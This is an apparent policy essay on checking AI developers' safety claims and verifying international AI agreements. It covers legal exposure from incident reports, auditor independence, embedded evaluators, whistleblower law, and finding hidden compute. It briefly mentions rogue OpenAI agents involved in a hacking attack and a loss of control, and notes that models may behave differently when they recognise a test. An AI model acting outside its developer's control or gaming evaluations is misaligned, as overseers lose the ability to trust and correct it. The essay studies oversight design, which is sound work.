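Laws that require reports also make it easier to prove false statements made elsewhere. If a developer files an incident report with a regulator and later describes the incident differently to investors, a plaintiff can use the report to argue that the later description was false. The report's date helps show what the developer knew when it spoke to investors.

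A US court accepted this kind of evidence in a case about driverless cars, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Federal and state rules required the company to report what had happened, but the public got the full account only after California suspended Cruise's permit.

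Investors sued, and in March 2025 the court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and let key claims proceed. It found that the two differed enough for investors to allege both that the statements were false and that the company had the state of mind required for fraud.

The court also found that Cruise's phrase "fully driverless" was too vague to support a legal claim, but that "Level 4" autonomy was specific enough because an engineering standard defines it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that says its new model is below the Critical threshold in its framework is making a statement that someone can test. If it only calls the model its safest yet, a court may dismiss this as ordinary advertising.

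Several AI laws now create records of this kind. California receives summaries of internal risks and reports of critical incidents, and New York will explicitly prohibit materially false statements in such filings. A new Connecticut law requires large developers to give their directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymised reports about catastrophic risk. Directors who received these summaries would find it hard to claim later that they did not know about the reported risks.

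OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face attack show how carefully such records have to be compared. In July the company told the public that its own security team had discovered the activity. California says in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. The two accounts may be compatible, since Hugging Face had announced the attack several days before OpenAI found that its own agents were involved. But OpenAI will probably have to explain the difference in court.

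Only someone who can see both records can compare them. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from the state's public records law, so journalists and rival governments normally can't do so. Companies can also respond by saying less in public. Pao and his co-authors, who are corporate lawyers, advise clients to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements because courts are less likely to judge it against a legal definition. The advice is legally sensible, but following it would make public statements vaguer.

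### Who should choose the auditor?

An auditor can look for false statements before anyone suspects one. To audit a safety framework, the auditor would ask for evidence that the developer kept each of its promises, and would repeat some of the tests. How much this achieves depends heavily on who hires the auditor and who reads the audit report.

Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. California has chosen a registry of AI auditors, which can help developers find an auditor and help the state track bad ones. But a registry does not require developers to hire an auditor, and neither does California's SB 53. Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board.

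An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters through a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there had to submit environmental audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

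The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the rest in the old system. The new rules changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent teams returned to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

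Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the main air pollutant in the study, but the researchers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors were therefore clearing at least 52 of every 59 violators. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the standard. Plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference didn't come only from assigning better auditors.

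An AI regulator could copy the central fund without much trouble. Developers would pay into it according to their size, and a public body would choose the auditors. The regulator could also repeat some of the tests. If an auditor reports 50 test results, five of them false, and officials repeat ten of the tests at random, they have about a 69% chance of picking at least one false result. If only one result is false, the chance drops to 20%.

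Some features of the trial may not carry over to AI. A second team can measure a chimney again with similar equipment, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and experts may disagree about what the result means. This also makes the accuracy bonus hard to award, because somebody has to know the right answer. The researchers also changed the rules all at once, so the trial can't show how much the central fund would achieve without the repeat measurements.

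The market for AI auditors is also much smaller. Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because it had hundreds of plants and many auditors, but only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and few people can audit them. One contributor to *Trust but Verify*, a guide that Ziosi and colleagues published in November 2026, has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Such moves are normal for people with rare skills, but an auditor in such a small field may later want a job with the company they are auditing. Random assignment would also force a developer to show its secrets to people it didn't choose.

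Another advantage for the Gujarat auditors was that the government had set the pollution limits. An auditor who checks an AI company against the company's own framework might truthfully report full compliance even if the framework is very weak. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to meet.

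Financial auditing avoids this problem because an independent board writes the accounting standards and the SEC oversees that board. AI has no equivalent yet. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body by early 2027. Common standards would make it easier to compare companies, and these three have much of the necessary expertise. But if they control the body, they will decide what their own auditors look for.

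### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can miss a lot when a developer releases several models a year. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with continuing access to its systems and staff. In principle, the evaluator could see a model during training, read security alerts as they come in, and compare test results with what the company publishes.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed embedded third-party evaluators as the first of three steps to pace AI development, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

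Both companies have since signed the White House accord. A yearly visit from an outside auditor would satisfy the accord but fall well short of the September pledges. It is unclear whether either company has given an evaluator a permanent place inside since those pledges. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless the company accepts third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

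OpenAI had several warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and an evaluator who saw all of them might have made the connection. But its own staff had the same information and missed it, so access alone wouldn't have been enough.

The terms of access will probably matter more than the evaluator's desk in the office:

- **Scope.** An evaluator who can see only the models that the company names will miss a project on a separate system.
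- **Reporting.** A finding that goes only to management may change nothing. The evaluator needs permission to go to a regulator, and ideally to publish at least a summary.
- **Dismissal.** If the company can end the contract at will, the evaluator has a reason to keep quiet about bad news.
- **Money.** An evaluator whom the company pays directly has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat's old system.

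Other industries have tried something similar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each can stay at one site. The plants' owners pay most of the commission's costs through fees, but they can't choose the inspectors.

Banking is a less encouraging example. American regulators have long kept examiners inside large banks, yet many of those banks got into serious trouble in 2008. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, David Beim reported that supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw. People who work alongside a company's staff every day can easily adopt their views. Rotating evaluators would help, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

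### Protecting whistleblowers

An employee may know about a misleading statement that no auditor would think to question. Protecting whistleblowers costs the state little money, but an employee who speaks up may risk losing their job and valuable shares, and being sued. Existing protections differ in whom they cover and what people can report.

| Protection | Who is covered | What they can report, and to whom | Main limit |
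|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues | Excludes contractors and most engineers |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected violations of any law, to a government agency or certain colleagues | Dangerous but legal conduct isn't enough |
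| EU whistleblower directive (for the AI Act, from August 2026) | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, to the company or an authority, and to the public in limited cases | The conduct has to concern a breach of EU law |
| US securities rules | Anyone with relevant information | Possible securities violations, to the SEC | The matter has to concern investors |

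SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. A developer can't retaliate against them or enforce a contract that stops them from making a protected report. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who raised the concern monthly updates on the investigation.

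The law's main weakness is its definition of a covered employee. A security engineer who investigates escaped agents probably qualifies, but a programmer who notices that the released model differs from the tested one may not, because assessing catastrophic risk isn't part of the programmer's job. The programmer could still use California's general law, but only to report something illegal. Someone in this position may need a lawyer to find out whether they're protected, and that could be enough to keep them quiet.

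The EU directive covers more people, including contractors. It protects disclosures to the press only in certain circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. When penalties exceed $1 million, the SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects, which partly compensates for a lost career. SB 53 lets an employee who wins a lawsuit recover legal fees but offers no such reward.

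Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from speaking up even when the law would protect them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. NPR reports that California now accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, though the state has yet to prove this in court.

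Developers need some confidentiality, and a disgruntled employee might exaggerate. SB 53 accounts for both concerns by limiting who can receive a protected report and by requiring the employee to have reasonable cause for their belief. But a developer can still use a confidentiality agreement to stop staff from talking to journalists.

Whistleblowing is also more likely to expose a secret when more people know it. If 200 employees know about a concealed result and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 employees, the chance is only 18%. The real figures could be quite different because colleagues often influence each other, but a developer can make exposure less likely by telling fewer people.

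SB 53 would have done little for Australia during the Medicare case. If an OpenAI employee had wanted to warn Services Australia in August 2026, while the company was waiting to tell it, SB 53 wouldn't have protected the disclosure, because it doesn't cover disclosures to foreign agencies. The employee could have gone to California's Attorney General if the breach seemed to involve a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, which is doubtful. Even then, the statute authorises the Attorney General to pass such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

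## Finding development that nobody declared

Auditors and evaluators inside a company can check only the work that the company shows them. A state that meant to break an agreement would probably keep its declared data centres compliant and train the forbidden model somewhere else. To find that project, other states have to look for what it needs, mainly chips, buildings, electricity and people.

Researchers usually measure such a project in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts by itself. Its share of the surrounding servers and network raises that to about 1.5 kilowatts, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser's *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). A project with 10,000 H100s would therefore need about 15 megawatts.

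| Evidence | What it shows | How ready it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture and sales | How many chips exist and who bought them | Sales records exist, but full tracking doesn't | Chips that owners hid or smuggled earlier |
| Data-centre equipment | Purchases of servers, switches, cooling and power gear | Customs and banks already run similar checks | Small or ordinary-looking purchases |
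| Power use and satellite images | Large buildings, cooling plants and heavy electricity demand | Works now for large sites | Most sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Inspections | Whether a building contains AI chips | Works now if the host state agrees | Sites nobody suspects |
| Intelligence and insiders | Whatever a participant knows or a spy can learn | Works now, with unpredictable results | Small, loyal teams |

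### Chip manufacture and sales

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors could follow each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could also estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines.

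*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight verification proposals and concludes that this kind of tracking would be enough for new chips. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today. If tracking failed, states could halt chip production, since only a handful of factories matter.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though it doesn't try to include smaller sites.

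Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even if new ones soon provide most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hundred thousand hidden chips can train the same model whether the world has 20 million others or 200 million.

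### Data-centre equipment

A large cluster needs a lot of equipment besides chips. Teague and colleagues describe a reference design in which 8,192 chips require 292 network switches. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro keep sales records that investigators could compare with declared clusters. Customs officials could look for imports that exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and banks could flag unusual payments.

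Governments already do similar work. Under the US Blue Lantern programme, officials check defence exports before and after shipment to confirm who the end user is. But a state can make some equipment at home, and intermediaries can hide the real buyer. The method also depends on the purchase looking unusual, so it could catch an order for thousands of switches but miss one for a few air conditioners.

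### Power use and satellite images

Analysts can use satellites to look for large data centres without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as visible signs of an AI data centre. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company documents to estimate what is inside. Its *Google Omaha* uses this method to estimate that one Google site in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for the computing equipment.

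Google built that site openly, in a country with public permits, so it was a fairly easy case. Smaller sites are much harder because their cooling equipment looks ordinary, as Koopmanschap and Barten show:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on buildings this small |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
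| 100 | 0.1–0.15 MW | Packaged air conditioners on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A test of automated detection supports the same conclusion. Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

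Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the US alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A heavy, steady load is therefore a reason to look at a site, but it doesn't prove a violation. MIRI's draft acknowledges this and suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter. The records usually come from the utility, so a foreign government needs either cooperation or spies to get them.

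These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Teague and colleagues studied data centres on the seabed and found that satellites would probably not detect the heat from a running site, but that construction and maintenance would be conspicuous. They consider disguised sites on land a more likely problem.

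Even for known sites, Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a data centre or how much of it that company uses, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one of several layers of verification.

### Inspections of suspect sites

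An inspector inside a large data centre would almost certainly recognise it as one. Inspections need no new technology, so states could begin them as soon as they agreed on access.

Inspections are too scarce to use without good leads. The New START nuclear treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. At 18 a year, inspectors would need between 19 and 74 years to visit each one once, and that count includes only buildings already known to be data centres.

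Other treaties let members demand an inspection at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has given its members this power since 1997, but none used it in the first 25 years. Accusing another member is a serious diplomatic step, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

A state can refuse to let inspectors into a suspected site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests that an agreement could count refusal as a violation and treat it as a sign that the state is hiding something, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This would prevent a state that is breaking the agreement from stalling without consequences, but it would also put pressure on a compliant state to show foreign inspectors a military site.

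### Intelligence and insiders

People can reveal a project of any size, including one that no satellite could find. Large training runs need many people, partly because faults are frequent. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a project with 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians have to fix the faults, and any of them might tell someone about the project.

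States can start using these methods immediately, since intelligence agencies already exist and whistleblower programmes are easy to set up. A determined government could stop its employees from contacting foreigners, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, though these work only if employees are willing to tell the truth or are bad at lying.

A government that learns of a secret data centre from a spy may be unable to prove to others that it exists without exposing the spy. Intelligence may also come too late, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, even though the programme had tens of thousands of staff.

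### Three proposals for verification

Baker and colleagues want states to build six layers of verification. In principle, each could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully, so a cheater would have to defeat all six:

1. Security features inside AI chips keep a record of what the chips do.
2. Network taps intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
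3. Sensors measure things like power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

A device in or beside a chip can't report on chips without one. The search for hidden data centres would therefore depend heavily on people and chip sales records, at least until every chip had one of these devices.

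MIRI's plan has a much stricter rule, under which a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The plan relies mainly on tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, argues that this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because training can be spread over several sites while chip production can't easily move.

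Under the draft treaty, authorities would bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These deadlines roughly match how long a cluster at each threshold would take to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations at the chips' full rated speed, which is about 12 days for 1,000 chips and 117 days for 100. But a cluster of 5,000 could reach the limit in under three days, a week before its monitoring deadline. To address this, MIRI says governments should already be tracking clusters of that size before the agreement starts.

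*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines what verification would still work under difficult conditions. It assumes that developers can spread training over many sites with almost no loss of efficiency, that AI methods improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that an agreement must also cover. It concludes that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. States would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. According to the paper, satellites and spies reveal only the broad outline of what another state is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power.

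The three groups disagree about when a project is too small to matter. Baker and colleagues deal with thousands of chips running for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Harack and colleagues would also cover small data centres, and MIRI would include even a cluster that could fit in a couple of server racks. The right threshold depends on how much a small cluster can achieve, which changes every year.

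They also disagree about how soon verification could work. MIRI thinks intrusive access can often replace missing technology. For example, if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner can switch them off and let the inspectors confirm it. This would work, but members would have to give up much more to join the agreement. Harack and colleagues look for methods that governments could accept while still using AI for sensitive work, so they expect a longer wait.

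MIRI is also more optimistic than Baker and colleagues about insiders. Its draft rates whistleblowers as "very useful" for international verification for clusters of every size above the limit. Baker and colleagues call whistleblowers' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. The Soviet case supports the more cautious view.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including these, and find more detail on controlling declared chips than on detecting hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. But they don't conclude that most research should focus on that search, since progress may be easier on other parts of the problem.

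### How large a hidden project could be

One MIRI author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the draft treaty, though he stresses that nobody knows. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, it would complete about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 500,000 |
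| Operations in 90 days | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Compared with GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵) | 1.6 times as many | 78 times as many |
| Compared with Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | 6% as many | 3 times as many |
| Power at 1.5 kW a chip | 15 MW | 750 MW |

Even the low guess is enough to repeat GPT-4's training run and is about 30 times MIRI's own limit. The high guess would allow a larger run than that of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates.

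The same arithmetic gives the size of the building. A training run as large as GPT-4's needs about 6,400 chips and 10 megawatts, which is at the limit of what satellites reliably find. One as large as Grok 4's needs about 160,000 chips and 240 megawatts, similar to Google's site in Omaha. A state could plausibly hide the smaller project in one building, but it would struggle to hide the larger one without splitting it up.

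The calculation leaves out several things, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- **Ownership.** The guess covers every unmonitored chip, wherever it is. Many would belong to people with no connection to each other, so a single project would have fewer.
- **Time.** A patient cheater could run 10,000 chips for a year and reach about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.
- **Wear.** Chips break, and a hidden project can't easily replace them. The stock of unmonitored chips should shrink as long as no new ones leak out.
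- **Other computing.** Developers also need chips for experiments before the final run, and for using the model afterwards.
- **Existing models.** A project that improves an existing model needs far less computing than one that starts from nothing. MIRI's draft has a lower limit of 10²³ operations for this reason.
- **Better chips.** Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by late 2028. That is about 0.44 kilowatts each, compared with 1.2 now.

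More energy-efficient chips could make satellite detection much less effective. If each H100-equivalent used 0.44 kilowatts, a 10-megawatt site could run about 23,000 of them, more than three times as many as at 1.5 kilowatts. Satellites might be just as good at finding 10-megawatt buildings in 2028 as they are now, yet miss projects with much more computing power.

### Training spread over many sites

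A cheater could avoid large buildings by splitting one training run across many small sites. MIRI's original draft forbade this but didn't make it easy to detect. Each site could stay below the 16-chip limit, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this. The paper presents a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks of sites. MIRI then added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, equal to the memory of 16 H100s, to its definition of a monitored cluster. In the simulation, this limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites.

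The extra cost would probably not stop a state prepared to spend billions, but the number of sites might. MIRI expects a project to need tens of thousands of them, with technicians visiting each one. If there are 20,000 sites and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered in a year, investigators have about an 86% chance of finding at least one that year.

Investigators who found one site would still have to link it to the others, however, and MIRI says only that inspections may turn up the evidence. The simulation also covers networks larger than any that developers have tried, and MIRI hadn't yet published the full study when it announced the change. MIRI's conclusion that such a project would be very unlikely to stay secret is plausible for a network of tens of thousands of sites, but weaker for a few dozen medium-sized sites guarded by a state's military.

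### When training needs less computing

Better methods cause a more lasting problem because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. The estimate that Scher and colleagues use is that this requirement has fallen by about a factor of three each year. After three years, it would fall 27-fold. A model as capable as Grok 4 would then take about 6,000 chips and 9 megawatts for 90 days. One as capable as GPT-4 would take about 240 chips and less than half a megawatt, which no satellite would detect.

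Monitoring would therefore have to reach smaller clusters every year. Scher and colleagues concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor them, and they think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

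MIRI would therefore ban the research that produces these gains. This is probably the most controversial part of its plan, and MIRI says it dislikes the ban too. But if MIRI is right about the trend, an agreement that limits only chips would slowly stop working even if nobody broke it.

### Watching researchers as well as chips

Monitoring chips wouldn't be enough to enforce such a ban. About two-thirds of the algorithmic innovations in one early analysis took less computing power to develop than 16 H100s provide, so a team could do that work on a cluster too small for MIRI's draft to cover.

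MIRI answers that developers often have to test a new method at a larger scale before they can rely on it. Under its draft, inspectors would see the code for every run above 10²² operations on monitored chips and check that it used only approved methods. An unfamiliar technique would be a sign of forbidden research. A team with hidden chips could still test its ideas on them, so these inspections help only if investigators have already found most of the chips.

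Scher and colleagues also propose monitoring researchers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview them, protect those who report violations and place auditors in their organisations. One MIRI author guesses that if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI, progress in algorithms would slow to about a third of its present rate, so a threefold gain in efficiency would take three years instead of one.

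That would give an agreement more time, but the plan has two weak points. MIRI hasn't settled on a workable definition of the research it wants to ban, and without one, inspectors can't tell a violation from ordinary software work. The plan also assumes that people do the research, and OpenAI already claims to have an automated research intern. The more of the research AI models can do, the less a government learns from knowing where the best researchers are.

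Finally, MIRI argues that likely discovery and severe punishment would deter cheaters. The draft allows penalties that start with sanctions and could end with the destruction of a violator's AI infrastructure.

Several mediocre detection methods could together deter cheating. If five independent methods each had a 20% chance of finding a project, the combined chance would be about 67%. In the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal holds if the chance of detection per period is at least 43% when the gain from cheating is moderate, or 93% when it is large, so 67% would be enough only in the moderate case. However, the five methods in the first table aren't fully independent, because a small project buys fewer chips, draws less power and employs fewer people, which makes it harder to find by any of them.

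Severe penalties also do more harm when they are imposed by mistake. A state with no secret data centre can't prove that it has none, because there could always be another building that inspectors haven't searched. Governments would probably have to treat an unexplained electricity load or a missing shipment of chips as grounds for an inspection, and save the harsher penalties for violations that inspectors find or for a refusal to let them in.

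## Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Honest states have sometimes refused inspections. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. A minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Some proposals for AI agreements would nevertheless count a refused inspection as a violation, on the assumption that an honest state would let the inspectors in.

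Inspectors who check for one thing nearly always see other things too. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

### How much access a deal can bear

In an open deal, the monitored state, B, lets the monitoring state, A, see more than its own spies and satellites could. This raises the chance that A detects cheating, but it may also help A in a later war or arms race. An open deal therefore has to meet two conditions:

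- **Transparency.** A must see enough to deter B from cheating in secret. The condition is nearly the same as for a closed deal, but with the higher chance of detection.
- **Security.** A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Coe and Vaynman write the security condition roughly as follows:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

X is what A would get from conflict while B is still open to monitoring. W is B's value once it has new arms, and V is what B can expect without a deal. As before, one period of arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and δ is the weight on the next period.

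The right side is the total value A and B can ever share. The left side is the value of the current period plus what each could get by leaving the deal. A's best way to leave is to strike, or start its own build-up, while it still benefits from access. B's is to expel the inspectors and then arm openly. If the left side is larger, no division of the value will keep both parties in the deal.

In an invented example, δ is 0.9, so the total is 10, while λ stays at 0.2 and k at 0.05. Conflict leaves A with 7 and B with 2, and destroys the remaining 1. B would get 5 if it managed to arm. Suppose also that A detects nothing without access, that B loses whatever A gains from access, and that this gain is proportional to the chance of detection.

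| What full access is worth to A in a conflict | Lowest detection chance that deters B | Highest detection chance B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.46 | No |

In the last row, the minimum access needed for transparency is higher than the maximum that security allows, so no level of access works. The deal fails once full access is worth more than about 0.84 to A, which is less than a tenth of everything at stake.

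Coe and Vaynman prove that if access reveals nothing useful except compliance, some level of access always supports a deal. Suppose A could see everything. If B armed, A would know at once and respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so B would gain nothing by signing and then cheating. Keeping the deal would save both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and they could divide the savings. This holds even if the weapon is decisive and A is slow to respond. Detection doesn't have to be perfect either, because B would risk losing its share of the savings by cheating.

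Fear of cheating can explain why states fail to agree only if transparency is also dangerous for them. Otherwise, a state could always dispel that fear by being transparent.

### Iraq and the test ban

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the US invaded in 2003, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to US efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, which inspections could help succeed. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

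The sites inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Iraq to show them. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Nearly all the obstructed visits were to sites like these.

Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might fear for its safety. The suspicion was understandable, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

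Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman answer that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that the American-led survey after the invasion settled the question at modest cost. But that survey took place under occupation, when Iraq was about as open to inspection as a state can be. They also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which holds only if weapons were the decisive American motive. The case is better evidence of why Iraq refused than of what would have happened if it had agreed.

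The test-ban talks of 1963 show how hard it is to agree on how much access to allow, even when both sides accept some. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited doubtful sites, where they could also spy. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the US wanted seven.

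Neither number followed from the science. If one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year were a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and 14% with seven. Real inspectors would choose better, but someone would still have to decide how much doubt was acceptable. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

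The US and the Soviet Union did better with the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The US had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Negotiators settled on narrower access and a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by neutron readings, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

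Under these rules, the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought they would see enough. In the table's terms, the sensor reduced the value of access in a conflict without greatly reducing the chance of detection.

### What a monitor would learn from a data centre

Suppose the US and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, a monitor would want several kinds of evidence from each data centre. Daley describes how much else that evidence could reveal:

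| Evidence | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Chip inventories | How quickly the state could mobilise computing power |
| Chip use and outages | Bottlenecks, and how reliable the country's computing is |
| Network layout and traffic | How the developer organises its training |
| The training work itself | Valuable methods, and which sites do military or intelligence work |
| A long series of simple compliance reports | How often the developer runs experiments |

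A leading state would worry most that inspectors would learn its methods, while a state that is behind might worry, as Britain did, that they would discover how little it has.

The technology affects how severe this problem is. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who look at two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Inspectors need more access when it is low. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is high, inspectors will come across more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

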